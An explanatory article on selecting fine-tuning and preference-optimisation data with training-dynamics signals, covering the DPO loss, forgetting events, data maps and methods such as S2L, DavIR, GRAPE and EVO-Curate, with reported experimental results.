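# Selecting training data with training-dynamics signals and balancing chosen and rejected responses

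## The data, the losses and the selection problem

Data selection means choosing which examples from a larger collection to use for training a machine-learning model. Developers of language models select data to save computation and exclude bad examples, and sometimes because training on everything makes a model worse at the one task they care about. Many filters use only features of an example's text, such as its length, its language or its resemblance to an encyclopaedia article. Training-dynamics signals are instead statistics that a developer records for each example while a model trains, such as the probability the model assigns to the example at several points in the run, or how strongly the example affects the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers were already ranking examples by how easily a network forgot them in 2019, according to Princeton's *Using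 LESS Data to Tune Models*, a post by the developers of one selection method.

Preference optimisation makes such a ranking harder because each example holds two responses, one to move towards and one to move away from, and the developer must keep or drop them together. This stage of a language model's training usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and a round of learning to imitate good answers.

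### Training on single responses

An example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has two parts, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that the model should learn to give. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Because that product is tiny, people work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood:

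$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_{|y|},\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $p_t$ is the probability it gives to $y_t$, the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before that one, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −2.30, or −0.77 per token. Ranking by summed log-likelihood largely puts short responses first. A hundred tokens at probability 0.8 each sum to −22.3, while ten tokens at only 0.5 each sum to −6.9. Many studies therefore divide by length.

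The SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the $N$ examples in the training set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The optimiser moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. (Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, first rescales the gradient using running averages from earlier steps.) Each example has its own gradient, and a training step combines the gradients of a small batch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some point in the run. A developer who saves checkpoints early, midway and late in the run can later compute any example's likelihood or gradient at those points. *Learning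 to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), for instance, tracked 500 examples by evaluating the model's predictions on them every 100 updates.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The label is only comparative, so the chosen response may be poor, or the rejected one good. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an evaluation set, in which the prompt asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response the assistant admits that it doesn't know, while the worse one is a fluent account with errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Preference models, which are networks trained to predict human choices, strongly favoured the worse response.

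The older way to learn from pairs takes two stages. Developers first fit a reward model that scores responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's own outputs without letting it drift far from where it began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches the same objective with a single loss. Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. The $r$ terms are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Next, they compare the policy with a reference model through the log-likelihood ratio of a response,

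$$\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and show that, for the policy which best trades reward against drift, the reward of a response is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is intractable, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward margin $m$, and the loss follows from it:

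$$m=\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

In these formulas, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is normally a copy of the SFT model from which the policy starts. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises drift from the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the training set. When no SFT model exists for the data, Rafailov and colleagues fit one to the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

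The gradient of the loss for one pair has a simple form. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w-g_l\big)$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, a number between 0 and $\beta$. It is large when the policy orders the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate. The bracket is a direction in parameter space. Because it is a difference between two terms, one for each response, the effect of either response depends on the other. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, find the same pattern in a simplified model of DPO, where each pair's update follows the difference between the features of its two responses and shrinks as the margin grows.

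Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and, after some training, the log-likelihood ratio to the reference is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. Over a response of 300 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 is an average increase of less than 1% in each token's probability. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.038. The table compares this pair with three others.

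| State of the pair | Chosen ratio | Rejected ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Both responses less likely | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |

At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so every pair in the pool has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.05. Neither the loss nor the implicit margin can rank the pairs until some training has happened. The second and third rows have the same loss even though the chosen response has become less likely in the third, and the margin alone doesn't show that drop.

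### What it means to select

Suppose the pool $\mathcal{D}$ holds $N$ examples and the budget allows $B$ of them. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, state the ideal choice as

$$\mathcal{S}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{S}\subseteq\mathcal{D},\;|\mathcal{S}|=B}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta_{\mathcal{S}};z)\big]$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{S}}$ are the parameters after training on the subset $\mathcal{S}$ alone and $P$ is the distribution of the task that matters. Nobody can search for this directly. A pool of 100 examples already contains more than $10^{20}$ subsets of size 20, and judging each one would take a training run.

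Practical methods therefore give each example a score and apply a rule to the scores. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls these two parts a utility function and a selection mechanism, and describes every method it reviews in these terms. Keeping the $B$ highest-scoring examples is often a poor rule, because two nearly identical examples get nearly identical scores and both are selected. Nayak and colleagues compared different rules on one set of scores, based on gradient similarity to a few examples of the target task. Cycling through the target examples and taking the nearest remaining candidate for each tended to work best at small budgets. Keeping the candidates with the highest similarity to any single target example did consistently worse on three of five tasks. The rule may also depend on the budget. *PPL-Factory* (2026) favours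 easy examples when it can keep a large share of the pool, moves to the middle of the ranking as the budget shrinks, and draws partly at random from that middle band when the budget is very small.

Any selection of $B$ examples should be compared with $B$ examples drawn at random from the same pool. Otherwise, a gain over training on the full pool could come simply from training on less data. Nayak and colleagues trained one model on each of three random subsets at every budget. Random selection often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially at larger budgets.

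Developers select training data with two different aims, and a score that suits one can fail at the other. Sometimes they want a small subset that represents the whole pool, so that a model trained on it behaves much like one trained on everything. A good subset then contains a close match for every example it omits. At other times they have a target task and a handful of examples of it, and want the data in the pool that will help most with that task. Princeton describes this as a shift from representativeness to relevance, since even an excellent example is of no use if it is about something else.

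Developers use preference data to make an assistant better in general, and no small set of examples defines that goal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) concede in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a fully reliable validation set is hard to obtain, and they instead used 3,000 pairs from the dataset that supplied their training pairs. A score tuned to such a set inherits any flaws in the dataset's labels.

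### Measures and datasets

Studies of preference selection often report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means the tested model is level with the baseline.

The judge is biased toward longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. They correct for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then setting the length difference to zero. With the correction, the win rate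 ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate is safer for data selection, because a rule that happens to keep pairs with long chosen responses can raise the uncorrected win rate without improving the answers.

Win rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran many of their experiments on the same 805 instructions, but with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured wins against the SFT model instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and found that this win rate can rise while accuracy on standard benchmarks falls.

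Preference accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of held-out pairs in which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%, and the realistic ceiling is well below 100% because the labels are disputable.

How disputable preference labels are depends on who made them. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which becomes the rejected response when training a harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, leaving out those where the worker reported only the weakest preference. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63%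 of the time on a sample of roughly 320 comparisons.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four answers allow up to six pairs per prompt, so users of the data must decide which pairs to form, and existing versions of the dataset differ on this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses both the original and a version with two answers per prompt, and rescores the answers with a separate reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked the labelled order in five public datasets against an independent reward model. For UltraFeedback and three of the others, the reward model agreed with the labels in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement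 must come from the reward model's errors, but a selection method that works on UltraFeedback may work partly because it removes mislabelled pairs.

### The order of work

The developer first trains on all or part of the pool, saving checkpoints and recording the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses separately, along with gradients if there is enough computing power. The reference model never changes, so one pass over the data yields all its log-likelihoods. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that computing them in advance also halves the peak memory of DPO training. The developer then scores the pairs and selects which to keep within the budget. Before training on the selected pairs, the developer should check for side effects by comparing them with the pool on properties the score was not meant to affect, such as length, topic and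 which model wrote each response. Finally, the developer tests the selection by starting a new run from the same initial model and comparing it with a run on a random subset of equal size.

Gao and colleagues split the UltraFeedback pairs in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half, and used each model to compute the loss on the half it had not seen. They did this for three random splits, averaged the three losses for each pair, and trained on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, easiest first. Each of the six scoring runs used half the data, so scoring took about as much compute as three full training runs. They chose to keep 50% of the pairs based on experiments evaluated on the AlpacaEval 2 instructions, then reported results on the same instructions. A developer who uses this method would do better to choose the percentage on one set of prompts and test on another.

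## Ranking examples by how their likelihood changes during training

An example's likelihoods at successive checkpoints show whether and when the model learned it, and whether the model later got worse at it. Researchers first tracked these likelihoods in classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and later in language models that write long answers.

### Forgetting events and data maps

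A neural network that trains on one task and then on another tends to lose its ability at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) looked for the same effect among examples within a single task in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. They counted a forgetting event each time the network misclassified a training example it had previously classified correctly. An exact count would have required testing the whole dataset after every update, so they checked each example only when it came up in a training batch, which gives a lower bound. Examples that the network never classified correctly have no forgetting events by this definition, but the paper ranks them with the most forgotten.

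On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network learned 91.7% of the training images and never forgot them in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, it did so for 31.3%. The forgetting counts depend little on chance, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds. Toneva and colleagues then removed the least forgotten CIFAR-10 images and retrained. They could drop a large part of the training set without losing accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they dropped images at random.

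Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 images with no forgetting events (unforgettable) and 5,000 with at least one (forgettable). The network stayed accurate on the unforgettable images while training on the forgettable ones, but its accuracy on the forgettable images dropped sharply while it trained on the unforgettable ones. The unforgettable images are largely redundant, since a network that learns the forgettable ones also gets most of the unforgettable ones right.

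Mislabelled examples are also hard to learn. When Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images were forgotten the most, and none was unforgettable. Keeping the most forgotten examples therefore removes redundant easy ones but also keeps mislabelled ones.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, replaced the right-or-wrong record with the probability that the model gives the correct label. Over $E$ epochs (full passes through the training data), they compute two statistics for example $i$:

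$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

Here $p_e$ is the model's probability at the end of epoch $e$. The mean $\hat\mu_i$ is the example's confidence and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ is its variability. Plotting every example by these two numbers produces a data map. Most examples are easy, meaning they have high confidence and low variability. Examples with high variability are ambiguous, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard. The table shows four examples from a task with two labels, where a probability above 0.5 counts as correct.

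| Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 | Easy |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 1 | Ambiguous |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 (never learned) | Hard, or mislabelled |

The model learned one of the two ambiguous examples steadily, but learned, lost and relearned the other. Both have the same confidence and variability because neither statistic depends on the order of the epochs. A developer who cares about this difference has to keep each example's likelihood from every epoch, in order.

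To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank commonsense problems. They tested it on held-out WinoGrande problems and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar test that other researchers wrote independently.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande (%) | Accuracy on the outside test (%) |
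|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hard third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

The model trained on the ambiguous third did better on the outside test than the one trained on the full dataset, and only slightly worse on WinoGrande itself. Ambiguous thirds of three other datasets gave similar results. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, the model did no better than chance, although it could still learn from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples made training work again. A developer who needs a small training set therefore can't just take the examples with the highest variability.

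The hard third may have done so well because WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels carefully. To see how labelling errors behave, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the training examples, all easy ones, and retrained. The flipped examples moved to low confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from clean examples perfectly, while one using only variability did much worse. On the original datasets, the confidence classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples. Low confidence is thus a good reason to inspect an example,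 but deleting every flagged example will also remove some that are difficult but correctly labelled.

### From class labels to long responses

The probability of a class label can reach 0.98, and the prediction is either right or wrong. The probability of a long response, however, stays close to zero at every checkpoint, no matter how well the model has learned it, and the model will almost never reproduce it word for word. Developers therefore usually track the loss per token and define a forgetting event as an epoch in which that loss rises.

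In *DavIR*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this version of forgetting on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by a language model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on subsets of different sizes and measured its AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4. With 5,000 examples, training on the least forgotten gave a win rate of 16.7%, compared with 13.4% for the most forgotten. With 9,000, the most forgotten did better, at 18.9% compared with 17.7%. This agrees with the WinoGrande experiments, where the model needed some easy examples when there was little data. The best end of the ranking to keep can therefore change with the number of examples selected.

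Long responses tend to have a lower loss per token because later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict. Dividing total loss by length therefore doesn't remove the effect of length. Zhou and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.68 to −0.97 between per-token loss and length for four models on three datasets. Suppose the first 20 tokens of any response have a loss of 2.0 each and later ones 0.5. A 20-token response then has a total loss of 40 and an average of 2.0, while a 200-token response has a total of 130 and an average of 0.65. The short response looks easier by the total and the long one by the average, even though both have the same loss at every position they share. A developer using either measure should compare the lengths of the kept and dropped examples, or rank examples only against others of similar length.

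Averaging loss over tokens also hides errors. If a 200-token solution to a maths problem ends in the wrong number, and the loss on that token is 6 higher than it would be on the right one, the average loss rises by only 0.03. Confidence identified flipped labels almost perfectly in WinoGrande because the label was the whole output. In a long response, a fatal mistake can take up very few of the tokens, so low likelihood is a much weaker sign of error.

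### Clustering loss trajectories with S2L

*SmallToLarge* (S2L), which Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) designed for supervised fine-tuning, groups examples by their whole series of losses instead of ranking them. The developer first trains a small proxy model on the pool and records the loss of every example at $T$ checkpoints. An example's $T$ losses form its loss trajectory. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar trajectories, separately for each source of data if the pool combines several. Yang and colleagues used 100 clusters.

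They then draw roughly equal numbers from the clusters, starting with the smallest. If $|S|$ examples are already in the selection and the budget is $B$, the quota for cluster $k$ of $K$ is

$$R_k=\frac{B-|S|}{K-k+1}$$

When a cluster is smaller than its quota, S2L selects the whole cluster and divides the unused places among the larger clusters. With a budget of 90 and clusters of 10, 200 and 1,000 examples, the first quota is 30, so S2L selects all 10 examples in the smallest cluster. The other two clusters then get (90 − 10)/2 = 40 places each, which is 20% of the middle cluster and 4% of the largest. A random draw would select about 7% of each cluster.

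The justification for thinning out large clusters is that examples with similar trajectories should have similar gradients and so teach the model much the same thing. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that the trajectories of examples $i$ and $j$ on the proxy differ by at most $\epsilon$, and that each example's trajectory on the proxy is within $\delta$ of its trajectory on the larger target model. Then, throughout the target model's training,

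$$\big\|\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_j\big\|\;\le\;c\,\big[(\epsilon+2\delta)+CD^2\big]$$

where $C$ limits the curvature of the loss, $D$ limits the size of the parameter vector and $c$ is a constant. The last term doesn't shrink when the trajectories match, so even identical trajectories don't guarantee identical gradients. A trajectory is also a short list of numbers, while a gradient has millions or billions of entries, and two unrelated examples may have similar losses by coincidence.

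The practical evidence for the grouping is better. On MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 maths problems with solutions, most clusters from a 70-million-parameter proxy model consisted mainly of one topic. These clusters separated topics more cleanly than clusters based on the internal representations of a fully fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model.

In S2L's best-known result, Pythia-410M reached a higher average accuracy when trained on 30,000 MathInstruct examples, 11% of the total, than when trained on the full dataset. None of the other selection methods compared beat random choice at that size. However, Yang and colleagues gave every run the same number of training steps, so using the smaller subset did not shorten training. The model went through the subset about 26 times and the full dataset three times. In another experiment, they halved the data and kept the number of epochs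 the same, which halved training time. Llama-2-7B then averaged 49.1% on three tests related to the training data, compared with 47.7% when trained on the full dataset. On three less closely related tests, it averaged 48.2%, compared with 50.4%.

S2L's gain over random selection is modest. With the model Phi-2 and 50,000 training examples, S2L averaged 55.8% on the related tests and 57.3% on the others, compared with 52.9% and 54.1% for a random subset. S2L also beat random selection at summarising radiology reports, where training on half of the data matched or beat training on the full set on three measures of similarity to the doctors' own summaries.

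On general instruction data, the advantage over random choice has mostly disappeared. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used S2L to pick about 350,000 examples from a pool of 1.03 million, and compared this with choosing one random response per instruction. S2L's average over six scores was lower for Llama-3.1-8B (31.7 against 32.8) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7 against 46.1), but higher for Mistral-7B (29.6 against 28.1). Random choice covered every instruction in the pool and S2L did not have to, which may explain part of the difference. Mistral-7B was also the only one of the three models used as its own proxy, because its family had no smaller model.

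S2L does not check whether examples are correct. If mislabelled examples keep a high loss throughout training and form a small cluster, the quotas will keep a larger share of them than a random draw would. A developer should read a few examples from each small cluster before training on it. Very easy examples cause less trouble because even a huge cluster of them is cut to the same quota as the others, and the ones that remain can still help training get started.

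### When a small model can score data for a large one

The theorem behind S2L assumes that losses on the proxy stay close to losses on the target model. If a proxy is too weak, different examples will be difficult for it than for the target. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) tested this for data maps in *FTFT*. They used models of different strengths to find the most ambiguous third of MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and trained the larger model DeBERTaV3-Large on each selection. The outside test was AdversarialNLI, which consists of questions that people wrote to fool such models. The table gives results for its first round.

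| Model that chose the data | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI (%) | Large model on MultiNLI (%) | Large model on AdversarialNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 82.1 | 90.8 | 50.7 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 89.4 | 62.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 87.8 | 90.8 | 60.1 |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 91.2 | 90.9 | 59.0 |
| None (all data) | – | 91.2 | 59.9 |

Data selected with a somewhat weaker model worked as well as data selected with the large model itself, but data selected with TinyBERT or ELECTRA-Small worked poorly. It also worked poorly for training ELECTRA-Large, so the problem was the scoring model rather than a mismatch between model families. With the data selected by ELECTRA-Small, the large model lost almost nothing on MultiNLI but nine points on the adversarial questions, so an ordinary validation set would have missed the problem.

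Du and colleagues attribute the failure to how slowly weak models learn. A capable model predicts simple examples well from the first epoch, so their probabilities barely change, and it learns difficult ones gradually. A weak model is still learning the simple examples late in training, so their probabilities change a lot and the data map classifies them as ambiguous. The weak model never learns the difficult examples, so their probabilities stay flat and low. Selecting the ambiguous third therefore yields mostly easy data.

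This suggests a way to check a scoring model without training the large model, by counting the examples that are in neither the half of the pool with the highest variability nor the half with the lowest confidence. With a good scoring model, the two halves overlap almost completely, so nearly 50% of the pool is left as easy. DeBERTaV3-Base left 46.7% and TinyBERT less than 20%. Du and colleagues worked only with classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to long responses, but the mechanism should.

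S2L seems to work with weaker proxies, probably because it uses the proxy only to find which examples behave alike, not which are difficult. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M gave similar results as proxies for Pythia-410M, and a proxy trained on only 100,000 of the MathInstruct examples also worked. Recording losses at closely spaced checkpoints helped more than spreading the same number of checkpoints across the run.

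Another option is to correct the small model's scores with information from the large one. STAFF, which the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes, scores the pool with a small model and then shifts the budget towards the parts that matter more to the target model. The survey reports that this reduces selection overhead by up to 70.5% compared with standard methods. Consulting the target model is useful because a developer who never does so can't tell whether the small model's scores transfer to it.

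### Learnability, or how much loss fine-tuning removes

A trajectory can be reduced to its two ends. Zhou and colleagues measure the loss of each response under the base model, fine-tune that model on the whole pool and measure the loss again. Their score, DavIR, is the share of the original loss that fine-tuning removed:

$$S_{\text{DavIR}}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{tuned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{tuned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}$$

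The developer keeps the highest-scoring examples and trains the base model again on those alone. This drops examples whose loss hardly changed, either because the model could already predict them or because it couldn't learn them.

The numerator is DPO's log-likelihood ratio $\rho(y)$, with the tuned model as the policy and the base model as the reference, so multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward. The algebra is exact, but the word "reward" can mislead here because the tuned model learned by imitating the pool, without information about which responses were better. A high score means that training made a response much more likely, whether or not the response is good.

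Zhou and colleagues divide by the base loss because the plain difference correlates closely with length. For Gemma-2B on Alpaca, the division reduced the absolute rank correlation with length from 0.75 to 0.30. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reduced the correlation from 0.58 to 0.06. But the correction doesn't work on every dataset. With the same model on a set of short programming tasks, it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.62.

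In both GPT-4 and human evaluations, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B gave better answers after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples selected by DavIR, about 6% of the dataset, than after training on all 52,000. Gemma-2B needed more data. With 3,000 examples, its win rate was 10.8% using DavIR and 10.6% using a random subset, compared with 18.3% using the full dataset. With 6,000 examples, it was 20.2% using DavIR and 16.1% using random selection. DavIR therefore worked on both model families, but developers can't assume that 6% of the data will be enough for another model.

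DavIR scores are also specific to the model that produced them. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B agreed on only 516 of their top 800 examples. When LLaMA-7B trained on its own selection of 8,000 examples, it scored 1.125 against its fully trained version, where 1 means equal. When it trained on the 13B model's selection, it scored 0.825. A data map from a smaller model can work because it only has to identify a broad region of ambiguous examples, whereas DavIR depends on what a particular model has yet to learn.

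These rankings work less well for mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found no subset of GSM8K that clearly beat training on more of it, and accuracy rose almost linearly as they added data. They suspected that either LLaMA-7B had too little mathematical ability or loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to solve a problem. The S2L experiments favour the second explanation. Phi-2, trained on the 50,000 MathInstruct examples whose loss fell most, averaged 48.9% on the related tests, four points lower than when it was trained on a random subset. Phi-2 could already solve more than half of the GSM8K test problems before fine-tuning, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

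DavIR can give noisy examples high scores because the tuned model has trained on the examples it scores. If the model memorises a wrong answer, the loss falls and the answer looks learnable. Reducible Holdout Loss, the older method that DavIR simplifies, avoids this by using a second model trained on separate data. Dividing by the base loss can also promote examples that the base model already predicts well. A response whose loss per token falls from 2.0 to 1.2 scores 0.40, while one whose loss falls from 0.10 to 0.05 scores 0.50, even though the base model already gave its tokens a typical probability of 0.90. A developer can guard against this by excluding examples with a very low base loss before ranking the rest.

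Zhou and colleagues also applied the same division to preference training, dividing each response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by the absolute value of its log-likelihood under the reference model. On UltraFeedback, this cut the correlation between the objective and the two responses' difference in length from 0.38 to 0.07, and raised one 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score by a relative 8%. Although the method changes the loss rather than the selection of examples, the result suggests that length also distorts likelihood comparisons between the two responses in a pair.

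### Likelihood as a measure of fit

Zhang, Dai and Peng's GRAPE method needs only one likelihood per response, which the developer can compute before any training. For each instruction, the developer gathers responses from several sources and keeps the one with the highest probability under the target model. The idea is that fine-tuning data is tiny compared with pretraining data, and responses in an unfamiliar style may damage what the model already knows.

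The first test used about 80,800 reasoning and coding problems. Zhang, Dai and Peng collected roughly ten extra responses per problem from models of various sizes and discarded those with wrong final answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% on the benchmarks after training on GRAPE's choices, compared with 38.8% after training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the set, and 31.7% after training on three times as many randomly chosen responses. The 405B model's answers had passed the same check as GRAPE's choices but were less like what Llama-3.1-8B would have written.

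GRAPE's test on general instruction data used the pool in which S2L had mostly failed to beat random choice. GRAPE averaged 35.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 31.9 for Mistral-7B and 48.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, which was 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than training on a random response for each instruction. It also beat training on every response in the pool. Keeping the least probable responses did worse than choosing at random, which supports the idea that GRAPE's gains came from how well the responses fit the model.

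GRAPE and DavIR use different criteria, but these don't conflict because the two methods make different selections. GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction and favors those that are already likely, without dropping any instructions. DavIR compares examples with different instructions, favors those whose responses become much more likely with training, and drops most of the examples. A developer could use GRAPE to choose the responses and another score to choose the instructions.

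Responses that fit a model more closely are not always better training data. A model's own responses fit it best, and Zhang, Dai and Peng tested these too by fine-tuning a model, sampling solutions from it and training a fresh copy of the base model on them. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 36.8% with the original data to 29.4%, and the other models they tried also got worse. They attribute the drop to a loss of diversity. Another likely reason is that a model learns little from responses it would have given anyway. GRAPE can fail on very easy instructions for the same reason.

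GRAPE relies on prior filtering when the data is noisy. In the reasoning test, the wrong answers had already been removed, and Zhang, Dai and Peng took only the winning responses from preference datasets. Without such a filter, a common misconception could easily be more probable than the correct answer, and GRAPE would keep it. Length biases this ranking too, whether the developer uses total log-likelihoods or per-token averages.

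### Scores that change as the model learns

All of these scores go out of date. An example that is ambiguous in the first epoch may be easy by the third, and a selection made once at the start can't reflect that. *Learning from Evolving Training Dynamics* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes EVO-Curate, which updates its scores during training. It combines an example's current difficulty with how much its difficulty has varied so far. A scheduler then samples training data to match the model's growing ability, and maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, to keep the sampled data diverse.

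EVO-Curate therefore doesn't permanently drop any examples. It trains more often on those that suit the model's current level and less often on the rest. Zhang and Liu report relative gains of up to about 10% over standard training on instruction following, mathematics and code. The method uses past variability as well as current difficulty because variability can distinguish an example that the model is gradually learning from one it will never learn, and current difficulty can't. But a response with a wrong answer may vary as much as a difficult correct one, and EVO-Curate has no other information to tell them apart. Very easy examples are less of a problem, because their scores can fall as soon as the model has learned them, and the push for diversity should stop them from disappearing.

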